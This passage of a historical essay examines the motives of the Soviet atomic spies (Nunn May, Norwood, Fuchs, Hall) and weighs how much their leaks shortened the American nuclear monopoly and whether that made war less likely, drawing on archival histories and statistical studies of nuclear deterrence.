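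Nunn May's two accounts can both be true. He may have begun by warning an ally about a German weapon and come to worry about an American monopoly by 1945. But neither suggests that he would have passed Soviet secrets to the West, and his years as a communist make it unlikely. His 1946 statement is good evidence that the American monopoly troubled him, but much weaker evidence that he would have objected to any country's monopoly.

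### Norwood's wish to keep Russia abreast

Melita Norwood's explanation came last and is the easiest to mistake for a wish for a balance of power. She worked as a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association in London, which studied metals for the atomic project. *The Mitrokhin Archive*, by historian Christopher Andrew and former KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin, revealed her spying in September 1999, when she was 87. She told reporters she had thought her material might help Russia keep abreast of Britain, America and Germany. She also said she had acted not for money but "to help prevent the defeat of a new system" that had given ordinary people affordable food and fares, education and health care.

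Norwood's remark about keeping abreast resembles an argument for parity. But Soviet intelligence recruited her in 1937, before anyone had split the uranium atom and so before there was a nuclear monopoly to break. She went on spying until she retired in 1972, more than twenty years after the monopoly had ended, when the Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal of its own. Her remark about saving a social system explains those 35 years much better, because someone with that aim has no reason to stop at parity.

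Andrew ranks Norwood as the most important British woman in the KGB's history and the longest-serving of its British spies. Her importance to the Soviet bomb is harder to establish. Her office dealt with metallurgy, which matters for building plutonium-producing reactors, but it gave her no access to bomb design comparable to what Fuchs had at Los Alamos.

### Keeping a secret from an ally

The Soviet Union was fighting Germany alongside Britain from June 1941 and alongside the United States from December 1941, but both allies kept their work on the atomic bomb secret from it. Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Britain and America pooled this work under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 and agreed not to tell third parties about it. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman finally told Stalin that America had a powerful new bomb,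 but he did not say that it was atomic.

The argument from alliance is that a country doing much of the fighting deserves to know about a weapon that could decide the war, or that the enemy might use against it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy listed this first among the justifications it attributed to the spies. It added the scientific tradition of free exchange and the hope that atomic energy would help a backward country to industrialise. It did not list fear of an American monopoly, although it reprinted Nunn May's statement in the same report.

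In court, Nunn May's barrister asked a prosecution witness whether Russia had been a gallant ally in February 1945, and the prosecutor objected that he had not mentioned Russia. At the trial in May 1946, the Attorney General said there was no suggestion that the Russians were enemies or even potential enemies. The offence was giving information to any unauthorised person, so Nunn May was equally guilty whoever received it. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and called it "crass conceit" to decide such a matter for himself.

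The judge's point applies especially to the argument from alliance. Two elected governments had considered whom to tell and decided not to tell Moscow. They may have been wrong, but an alliance is an arrangement between governments. It does not authorize an individual physicist to carry out the policy he thinks his own government should have adopted.

The argument is strongest for the dirty bomb. Nunn May believed that an ally faced a specific danger and had not been warned, and he could have warned it without handing over any technology. The argument weakens as the leaked material becomes more useful for building weapons, and it fails once the common enemy has surrendered. Nunn May kept leaking after Hiroshima, and Fuchs continued until 1949, by which time the alliance had given way to the Cold War. Anyone who defends their later leaks has to appeal to the balance of power or to communism.

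### How the affair helped to cut off Britain

Nunn May had wanted to make sure that atomic energy was not confined to the United States. News of the Canadian spy ring broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering a bill from Senator Brien McMahon to put atomic energy under civilian control. His original version left open the possibility of some exchange of scientific information with other countries. The Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed that August made it punishable by death to pass on "restricted data", which covered civilian as well as military knowledge. The title of the relevant section had changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

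The Act made no exception for Britain, which had helped start the project and sent scientists to Los Alamos. The Americans held that it overrode the wartime agreements.

Brown thinks the spy scandal helped those who wanted to keep the secrets at home. Many American scientists had been trying to end the monopoly lawfully by campaigning, with some success, for international control of atomic energy. Nunn May's plea that he had acted for mankind sounded just like opinions they were publishing in the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so in Brown's account his conviction cast doubt on their judgement and reliability.

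The reaction to Nunn May's spying went well beyond what he was known to have given away. In a March letter that a senator read aloud to the Senate, Groves wrote that it was very doubtful Nunn May had more than a general knowledge of how the bomb was built. But Groves also wrote that Nunn May, a British physicist cleared by British security, had learned important facts about America's plutonium reactors, which was as much an argument against sharing nuclear information with Britain as with Moscow.

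Congress would probably have restricted the sharing of atomic information even without the Nunn May scandal. Groves had tried to limit what the British learned since he took over the project. In November 1945 Truman signed a declaration with Britain and Canada that promised continued scientific exchange, but Groves, the Secretary of State and Truman's senior science adviser opposed its terms, and Truman soon abandoned it. Many Americans also believed that their country alone had the secret of the bomb and should keep it. The scandal's most likely effect was to make the Act's restrictions more severe, because it came while the text was still changing and weakened the people arguing for a looser one.

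British ministers began contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, and in January 1947 a small group of them secretly approved a nuclear weapons programme in response to the American monopoly. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told the meeting that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Nunn May was then in prison for a crime he had justified on much the same ground. Britain became the third nuclear power when it tested its first bomb in October 1952, partly because of the law meant to keep the technology in American hands.

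A limited arrangement in 1948 had restored some technical exchange between Britain and the United States, and after the first Soviet test Britain pressed for full collaboration. Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended what small chance there was of that. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, recalled that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". The wider alliance survived, and *What's the context* (2020), an essay on the British government's history blog, treats the case as one part of a broader Soviet threat that gave the two countries reason to stand together. The two governments did not sign a lasting agreement on sharing nuclear technology until 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite.

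## How much time the spies saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Most people who have estimated the spies' effect think they brought that date forward by one to three years. The historian Michael Gordin is more sceptical, and said in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council that the Soviets would probably have managed without spies "in not much longer". How much credit or blame the spies deserve for ending the monopoly depends on how much time they saved.

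### Where the estimates come from

In November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet work by between one and two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". Fuchs could therefore have told Moscow a great deal, but Dean had almost no way of knowing what Soviet scientists did with the information.

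Five months later the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. It reasoned that the American project would be that much further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned from spies by the end of 1945. One of its main examples was uranium enrichment. The United States had built three plants using three different methods, and gaseous diffusion, the one Fuchs knew best, had turned out to be far superior. The committee conceded that the Soviet Union might have broken the monopoly without the spies.

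The committee's list of spies oddly left out Hall, whom the FBI had questioned only the month before, and included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had passed on anything before he fled east in September 1950, a year after the Soviet test. The enrichment example is also weak. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, and the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Anything Fuchs revealed about gaseous diffusion therefore did not bring forward the 1949 test.

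Holloway wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, according to Carnegie Quarterly's review of the book, *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). He attributed these dates to "the best estimates" and pointed to the strength of Soviet physics, which had made good progress on explosive chain reactions before the German invasion stopped the work in 1941. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the atomic spies, calls his figure a subjective guess, but one that deserves some deference because he had studied the programme so thoroughly.

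Yuli Khariton, who ran the laboratory that designed the Soviet bomb, gave a similar figure. In Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton, interviewed at 89, said the intelligence "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". Former KGB officers were then claiming that spies, not scientists, had produced the Soviet bomb, a claim Khariton and Smirnov rejected in *The Khariton version*. Because he was defending his colleagues' work, Khariton is unlikely to have exaggerated the spies' help. But he was remembering events of more than forty years earlier, and he knew the design work better than the long effort to produce plutonium.

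*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives the usual range of estimates as one to two years. It also cites the writer Richard Rhodes, who chose two years because spies told the Soviets in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which they would otherwise have learned only in August 1945. Unlike most of the estimates, his is based on the gap between two dates. But the Soviet project did very little during that gap, so the early warning saved it much less than two years. In May 1945 Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw it, were asking for only 400 more people. Stalin made the bomb his first priority after Hiroshima.

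American forecasts from the 1940s are a rough check on Holloway's estimate, because the forecasters did not allow for spying. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of them. The physicists Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz and Leo Szilard expected a Soviet bomb around 1951, close to Holloway's date. But the CIA thought mid-1953 most likely, and General Groves told the Senate it would probably take twenty years. The forecasts varied so widely that some were bound to fall near Holloway's date.

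### Why a second source mattered

The Soviet leaders had good information about the bomb long before they trusted it. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet agent with access to British government files, sent Moscow the findings of a British scientific committee that thought a bomb was feasible. At first Moscow did nothing. The German army was approaching the city, and according to a KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, Beria suspected that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on work that had no future.

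Fuchs and Hall both reported that a plutonium bomb would need implosion, because the simpler method that works with uranium fails with plutonium. Soviet scientists could not check this at the time, since they had no plutonium to measure. But the two men used different couriers, and an American deception would have had to fool or control both spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that their agreement gave the Soviets some confidence that the information was genuine.

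Hall was more important than a list of his disclosures would suggest. Beria did not trust Fuchs's reports, so Hall's most useful contribution may have been to corroborate them by repeating what Fuchs had already said.

### Copying a bomb that worked

When sketches of the American bomb reached Khariton in the summer of 1945, he and his colleagues were already working on their own design, and they argued about what to do with the sketches. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki settled the argument in favor of the American design, because Stalin wanted a bomb as fast as possible and the American one had worked.

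Peter Kapitsa, perhaps the greatest Soviet physicist of the time, wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that the American way was "very long and expensive" and that Soviet scientists should find their own. He may have been right about the engineering. Two years after their first test, the Soviets exploded a bomb of their own design that was, by Khariton's account, much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. But an original design might have failed the first time, and the scientists believed they would lose their freedom or their lives if it did.

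Kurchatov wrote during the war that espionage had allowed his project to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". The warning about plutonium is the clearest example. Groves had bought up nearly all the world's known uranium, and the poor ore left to the Soviets was adequate for making plutonium but would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build. The spies therefore weakened the American attempt to control materials as well as information, because they told the Soviets how to use the ore they could get.

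Without Fuchs and Hall, Soviet scientists might not have discovered that the simpler bomb design fails with plutonium until their own reactors had made some. Their first experimental reactor started in December 1946. They would then have had to begin work on a harder design, which they had actually known about since 1945.

### Copying a bomb that did not

Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the bombs used on Japan. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a 1952 dispute between two leading physicists over what the Soviets had gained from these ideas.

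In May of that year Hans Bethe wrote to Gordon Dean that American calculations in 1950 had shown the early programme to be wrong on every important point. He argued that if the Soviets had started from Fuchs's information, they must have failed in the same way. He added that further work on those ideas would not have led directly to the working design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had conceived in 1951.

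Teller, who had pushed hard for the weapon, replied that the Soviets might well be ahead. He disagreed with Bethe that the 1951 discovery was accidental and thought that someone who kept modifying the early ideas could have made it. He also feared that Fuchs had given away radiation implosion, which was central to the new design. Scientists had discussed the principle at a 1946 Los Alamos conference that Fuchs attended.

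Russian records later supported each of them on a different point. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist, found in an archive closed to foreign scholars that Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion, though Fuchs told the FBI he had not. But the Soviet designers did not see its significance, and neither did Teller or Ulam until about March 1951. The Soviets kept working on their version of Teller's original, unworkable idea until early 1954. Khariton said of the spies' hydrogen-bomb information that "they did not realise it was all wrong". The hydrogen bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 used a different approach that Andrei Sakharov had devised.

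Bethe was right that the information did not give the Soviets a workable design. It first interested them in the hydrogen bomb and remained among the ideas they worked with, but it also led some of them to spend years on an approach that failed. Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb only weeks before the Americans tested it successfully, whereas his account of the hydrogen bomb described unfinished research, including mistakes that the Soviets then repeated.

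### Work that the spies could not do

Even the plutonium design needed a lot of checking. Khariton had sketches but not all the calculations behind them. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he told Higgins, to make sure it was not disinformation. Gordin said in a Carnegie Council talk that Beria set up parallel laboratories to test the material, and that a separate group of German scientists worked on the bomb as a backup. He added that the stolen papers gave no scale, so the Soviets could not tell how big the factories had to be. Holloway says that Fuchs's sketch of the bomb itself did include important dimensions.

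Few people were allowed to see the spies' material. Laboratory heads had to sign a promise not to spread it. Kurchatov could guide his colleagues only by suggesting promising lines of research, which gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many Soviet physicists believed they had built the bomb unaided and were shocked in the late 1980s to learn how much had come from spies.

Wellerstein thinks the repeated work makes the time saved very hard to quantify. Gordin goes further in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) and leaves open whether the Soviets saved any time at all, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right, because someone who checks a correct design does not have to work through the incorrect ones first.

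A stronger reason to doubt the higher estimates is that the Soviets were short of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs. In August 1945 the government did not know where its uranium would come from. Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first reactor. If the bomb also came a year sooner as a result, that one find saved as much time as all the spies together did by the lower estimates. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

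Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the reactor that made its plutonium started only in June 1948, and technical problems later forced the engineers to shut it down. The test seemed alarmingly early in Washington, but it came about two years later than Kurchatov had promised.

A country needs both a design and enough material to build an atomic bomb, so whichever takes longer determines when it can test one. If the Soviets could not have had enough plutonium before the summer of 1949, the stolen design saved only the extra time they would have needed after that to finish their own. Nobody knows how long that would have been. They tested their own design in 1951, which is consistent with a saving of two years, but they had less need to hurry once the copy of the stolen design had worked. The spies' limited information about making plutonium could have saved time more directly.

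### What the Americans published

Some of what the Soviets needed was available in print. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Its supporters thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon. Groves also wanted a clear line between what the project's scientists could discuss and what they could not. The rule was to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years.

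The report covered uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium production, and showed how large the effort had been, but it left out implosion. Szilard said it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel" (quoted in Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*).

Gordin thinks the Smyth Report and other public sources supplied most of the information the Soviet project needed, including how many plants to build and what factory workers had to understand. Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviets because spies had already told them much of it, and that it mainly confirmed what the spies had said. He mentions one exception, a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products choke off the chain reaction. The sentence appeared in the report's first version, but censors removed it from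 the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised that the missing sentence must be important.

Gordin and Ord may both be right, because they have different readers of the Smyth Report in mind. Kurchatov had seen the intelligence and learned little from the report. Thousands of engineers and workers were not allowed to see the intelligence, and for them a translation of the report served as a textbook. The spies mainly contributed the design of the plutonium bomb and the warning that the simpler method would fail. They also gave Kurchatov some facts before the Americans published them.

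In its estimate of 18 months, the Joint Committee credited the spies with some of what the American government gave away itself. The committee imagined giving the secrets to the United States early in the war, before the Smyth Report was published and before Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible. A fair comparison is with a Soviet Union that had no spies but had this public information.

### How much shorter the monopoly was

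The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. If the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the monopoly would have lasted about 61 to 73 months without them, so they shortened it by between a fifth and a third. If they saved three years, Khariton's upper figure, it would have lasted 85 months, and they shortened it by just over two fifths. If Gordin's doubts are justified, the reduction could be close to zero.

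The spies most plausibly saved the Soviet Union one to two years. They probably saved it at least some time, because the information about implosion was valuable and was not in the Smyth Report. Three years looks high because plutonium was scarce, and a design was of little use until the Soviets had enough plutonium to build a bomb.

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly but did not bring parity. The United States had 56 atomic bombs in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly. The Soviet Union had used its only bomb in the test, and Khariton suggested that it did not have another until 1951 because it lacked plutonium.

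## Whether ending the American monopoly made war less likely

David Greenglass testified that he agreed to spy after deciding that, if both great powers had the atomic bomb, "they would offset each other". He thought this might be the best way to achieve peace. The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, quotes him in an essay on the choices atomic scientists made.

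If the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, its first test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951. Whether they helped to keep the peace depends on what the earlier test changed. The later date would not have surprised Washington, because in July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951, according to Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*.

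Some effects could have lasted much longer than the time saved. A war that the Soviet bomb deterred in 1950 might never have broken out later, and a weapons programme that it provoked could have run for decades. The period was also unusually eventful, with Truman's order to develop the hydrogen bomb, the start of the Korean War and China's entry into it.

### American talk of attacking first

Some Americans did want a preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast the same day.

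Both men argued for an attack a year after the Soviet test, so the test had not ended such calls. The Soviet bomb may have made their case seem more urgent, because the Soviet arsenal would only grow. It also made an attack more dangerous, since even a few surviving bombs could destroy cities. Nobody can measure which effect was stronger, but Truman refused to attack both before and after the test.

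Lindorff's defence of Hall depends on American plans for a pre-emptive attack, but the plans Holloway describes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* don't show that one was coming. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In December the Joint Chiefs approved an emergency war plan called Offtackle. Under Offtackle, the Soviet Union would start the war by invading Western Europe, and the Allies would lose the continent, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. Officers had little reason to start a war that they expected to go this way.

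The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not attack, which is the simplest reply to the spies' defenders. The Federation of American Scientists grants that some of the spies may have feared a Western preventive war, but notes that the West "was not inclined to exploit its window of opportunity". A defender could answer that the American arsenal was small at first but growing fast, so an attack would have been more tempting in a fifth or sixth year of monopoly.

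But the Soviet test hardly removed the American temptation to attack. According to minutes from October 1949 cited by Holloway, the Soviet Union would have enough plutonium for a second bomb on 1 November and for a third on 28 December. Khariton remembered later dates, and the minutes, written before either date, may record only a schedule. Either way, the United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union in 1950 and 1951 and less to fear from retaliation than it ever would again, and it still did not attack.

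The Soviet army probably deterred Washington more than the first few Soviet bombs did. *Unfair fights*, a statistical study of preventive conflict against countries seeking nuclear weapons, found that the risk was greatest when a dominant power faced a rising rival with weak conventional forces. The Soviet Union was rising, but American planners expected its army to overrun Western Europe in a war.

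### Why Truman did not use the bomb in Korea

Hall suggested, more specifically, that a Soviet bomb saved China from atomic attack, and the Korean War is a fair test of that claim. Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950 and drove back the American-led United Nations forces. On 30 November Truman gave reporters the impression that General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, might be free to use the bomb. Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington for reassurance.

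According to Holloway, Truman never seriously considered using the atomic bomb in the Korean War. The Pentagon and the State Department studied the possibility several times and kept finding practical objections. Korea had few good targets. Dispersed troops would suffer little from a bomb, and one dropped near the front might kill UN soldiers. Bombing Chinese cities or bases in Manchuria would widen the war. America's European allies strongly opposed using the bomb, and using it against Asians a second time could have damaged the American position in Asia.

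Holloway does not list Soviet nuclear retaliation, though it could have added to two of these worries. A wider war looked worse if the Soviet Union might use atomic bombs in it, and Britain, which American planners expected Soviet aircraft to bomb, had particular reason to be nervous. But Washington would have had good grounds for caution even without a Soviet bomb. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* describes the restraint as a choice American leaders made when many of their citizens saw the bomb as merely a more effective weapon.

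Events in 1953 also count against Hall's suggestion. In February the new president, Eisenhower, told his National Security Council that it should consider using tactical atomic weapons in Korea, and in March he said that the taboo on using them would somehow have to end, even though the Soviet arsenal was larger by then than it had been under Truman. The change of president seems to have mattered more than the change in the nuclear balance.

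### Why Stalin approved the Korean War

Haynes believes the early Soviet bomb helped cause the Korean War, which is the most serious charge against the spies. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's communist leader, needed Stalin's permission to invade the South. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) uses Soviet records to trace how Kim got it.

Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to approve an invasion of the South, and Stalin refused. He said that the North's army was not strong enough, that American troops were still in the South, and that crossing the 38th parallel would break the agreement with the United States that had divided the country. The American troops left in June. In September Kim proposed a smaller operation to seize the Ongjin peninsula, just across the border. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, rejected this on 24 September, almost four weeks after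 the first Soviet atomic test. An early draft of its reply warned Kim that the Americans would "certainly move their troops into South Korea".

The September refusal is weak evidence that the bomb made no difference, because Truman had announced the Soviet test only the day before and Stalin had not yet seen how the Americans would react. His later behaviour is better evidence. In October he was still rebuking his ambassador for letting the North attack border positions, and Weathersby told an interviewer, in American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America*, that Stalin was extremely worried about war with the United States until at least November.

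On 30 January 1950 Stalin told Kim that he was ready to help. A Soviet summary of their talks in Moscow that spring lists his reasons. The communists had won the civil war in China without the Americans intervening to stop them, and Chinese troops were now free to help in Korea. China had since signed an alliance with the Soviet Union. Information from the United States also suggested that "the prevailing mood is not to interfere". According to the summary, the Soviet bomb and the strength of the Soviet position in North Korea reinforced this mood.

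Weathersby considers the information from America the most important of these reasons. She thinks it was probably NSC-48, a December 1949 policy paper that left the Asian mainland outside the line the United States meant to defend. She also thinks a British spy could have passed it to Stalin. If she is right, that leak did more to bring on the war than the atomic leaks did. Holloway gives most weight to the Chinese revolution and doubts that Stalin thought the nuclear balance had changed much.

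The summary is an imperfect guide to Stalin's thinking, since he was talking to an ally he was about to send to war. But he did not act as if he believed he had reached parity. He told Kim not to expect Soviet troops, especially if the Americans intervened, and made him get China's approval first. Kim had been asking to invade since before the Soviet test, and Stalin's other reasons for agreeing would have held without a bomb. The spies probably made Stalin's decision a little easier, but the war would probably have happened without them.

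The leaks that helped the Soviet Union build its bomb may have helped prolong the Korean War. When Chinese leaders debated whether to enter the war, those against feared that the United States would use atomic bombs to avoid defeat. Those in favour replied that China's Soviet ally now had the bomb too, which would deter the Americans. Without a Soviet test, their argument would have been weaker, though hostile troops would still have been approaching China's border. The fighting lasted until July 1953.

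### How the leaks affected American weapons

On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs dictated his confession, Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue developing the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, leave open whether Fuchs had any effect on the order. Pressure for the weapon had been growing since the Soviet test, even though in late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers had unanimously opposed developing it.

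Hirsch and Mathews are more definite about Truman's directive six weeks later, which turned the work into an all-out programme. The Fuchs case was public by then, and they say it clearly influenced the decision. Teller, the weapon's leading advocate, later called this ironic. It is more ironic that the ideas Fuchs had given the Soviets were unworkable, yet helped speed up the American programme because American leaders had to consider what he might have passed on.

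The spies were not responsible for the whole build-up. Jackson and colleagues point out that in July 1949, before the Soviet test, Truman had ordered a study of whether to speed up the atomic energy programme. After the test he asked for a wider review, which became the policy paper NSC 68. In April 1950, NSC 68 warned that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and called for rapid rearmament. The proposal looked unrealistic until the Korean War began in June. The American defence budget then tripled by 1953.

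If the Soviet test had come in 1951, Truman might have ordered the hydrogen bomb a year or so later, but he probably would have ordered it eventually, since Los Alamos had been studying the idea since the war. The United States first tested the working design in November 1952, and in 1954 exploded a version more than a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The spies therefore probably brought forward the most dangerous stage of the arms race, but there is little reason to think they caused it.

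### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known general case for Greenglass's prediction in a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better". He argued that leaders start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and that they often misjudge how a war will go. Nuclear weapons make that mistake much less likely, because anyone can see that losing even a few cities would outweigh almost any gain. A country can therefore deter a better-armed one if it has enough weapons that an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread gradually, so that governments had time to adjust.

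Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book they published together in 1995, replied that military organisations, with their own habits and interests, control the weapons in practice. He set out three conditions for stable deterrence: no preventive war while one side is catching up, forces on both sides that can survive a first strike, and no accidental or unauthorised use. He argued that these organisations, left to themselves, may violate all three. Officers tend to think war is coming anyway and is better fought early, and Sagan cited American generals who wanted preventive war in the early Cold War. Military organisations may also leave weapons exposed to attack out of routine, and their complicated safety systems can fail in ways nobody planned for.

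Other critics of Waltz also worry about unstable governments. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, weighs these dangers for India and Pakistan and still finds the logic of deterrence more convincing. Doubts about automatic stability go back to at least 1958, when the strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the belief that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made nuclear war extremely unlikely, as Narang and Sagan recall in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*.

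Waltz and Sagan could both cite the years around 1950. American civilians overruled the advocates of preventive war, as Waltz would expect, but those advocates included senior officers, as Sagan would expect. Waltz's kind of deterrence is harder to find so early. In the war plan Offtackle, the Joint Chiefs assumed that the Soviet Union would try some air attacks on the United States, and they still planned to fight a long world war.

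There is better evidence for mutual deterrence from 1955. By then both sides had tested thermonuclear weapons, and Eisenhower used a summit in Geneva to impress on the Soviet leaders what a nuclear war would do. Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, recalled coming home encouraged because "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s each nuclear power's leaders knew that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the others knew it too. Without the spies they might have reached this understanding a year or two later, so even if Waltz's argument is right, the spies can be credited with no more than preventing that delay.

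### Counting wars between nuclear states

Political scientists have also tested the argument statistically. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of countries, year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War was more likely when only one country had them and much less likely when both did. But pairs in which both had them took more risks in smaller disputes. Scholars call this combination the stability-instability paradox, because confidence that a conflict will not become nuclear makes limited fighting seem safer.

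These results support the spies' defenders because they make parity look safer than monopoly. But the estimated effect was absurdly large, implying that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two non-nuclear states. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted results* (Bell and Miller, 2013) traced the figure to a computational error.

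The raw numbers help to explain what went wrong. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, takes them from Rauchhaus's data:

| Pairs of countries | Pair-years with war | Pair-years without war |
|---|---|---|
| Both have nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| One or neither has them | 62 | 454,752 |

Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how much a factor multiplies the odds of an event. If the event never happens when the factor is present, the best-fitting multiplier is zero. The calculation can approach zero without reaching it, so a computer may report the tiny number it reached when it stopped.

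The table also shows that pairs without two nuclear states were at war in about one pair-year in 7,300. At that rate, the expected number of wars in the 805 pair-years with two nuclear states is about 0.1, so zero wars is the most likely result even if nuclear weapons make no difference.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the question with methods better suited to rare events and accounted for earlier conflict between each pair of states. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, and not significantly more or less aggressive in small disputes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller suggest that countries expand their interests after they get the bomb. If they are right, a monopolist may well bully other countries,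 as Hall feared, without being more likely to start a war.

Their analysis has so few cases that its result depends heavily on its assumptions, so it does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect on war. The data contain no wars between nuclear states, and a common correction for this amounts, in the simplest case, to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that this correction makes war look several times *more* common between nuclear states. Using Bell and Miller's data, Rainey (2016) found in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* that the same correction often shrinks estimates more than even a very sceptical researcher would want.

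The choice of comparison is also a problem. Most pairs of countries would never fight anyway, and Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) object in *No paradox here?* that a pair like Tanzania and Turkey reveals little about how two nuclear rivals would have behaved without the bomb. They studied three hostile pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined data from other pairs into an artificial comparison with a similar history, then looked at how the real pair diverged from it after going nuclear. Only one of the three showed the increase in conventional conflict that the paradox predicts.

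None of these studies can isolate the spies' effect. The time the spies saved covers only one or two yearly observations of the United States and the Soviet Union, and a yes-or-no measure counts the Soviet Union as fully nuclear even when it had only a handful of bombs. Bailo and Goldsmith's conflict rates begin in 1954, after that period.

In the newest study, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure that earlier research seems to have missed: indirect conflict, in which states oppose each other without fighting directly. They found it significantly more common between two nuclear powers. Korea looks like an early example, because Stalin armed the North and left the ground fighting to Koreans and Chinese, but the Soviet bomb may not explain his choice. He had told Kim that the Soviet Union was not ready to fight there, and without a bomb he would have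 had even more reason to stay out.

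## Scientists who feared the monopoly and did not leak

When the FBI investigated the Fuchs case, a Los Alamos scientist remarked that Fuchs was perhaps the only person there who had acted on a theory "accepted by almost all of them". Four decades later, the physicist Martin Deutsch explained the remark to the Federation of American Scientists. He said most people at the laboratory thought the Russians should be told that the bomb existed, because they would find out anyway and the secrecy would cause trouble after the war. Deutsch himself feared that the United States would keep the secret and then "start pushing the Russians around". Hall said much the same to Kurnakov, but nearly all his colleagues kept the secret, and a few tried to persuade their governments to change policy.

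### Bohr's case for telling Moscow

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who devised the first quantum theory of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British team. After several weeks at Los Alamos, he began to argue that Britain and America should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. In *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Aaserud (2006) describes how he then campaigned for this through ministers, ambassadors and judges.

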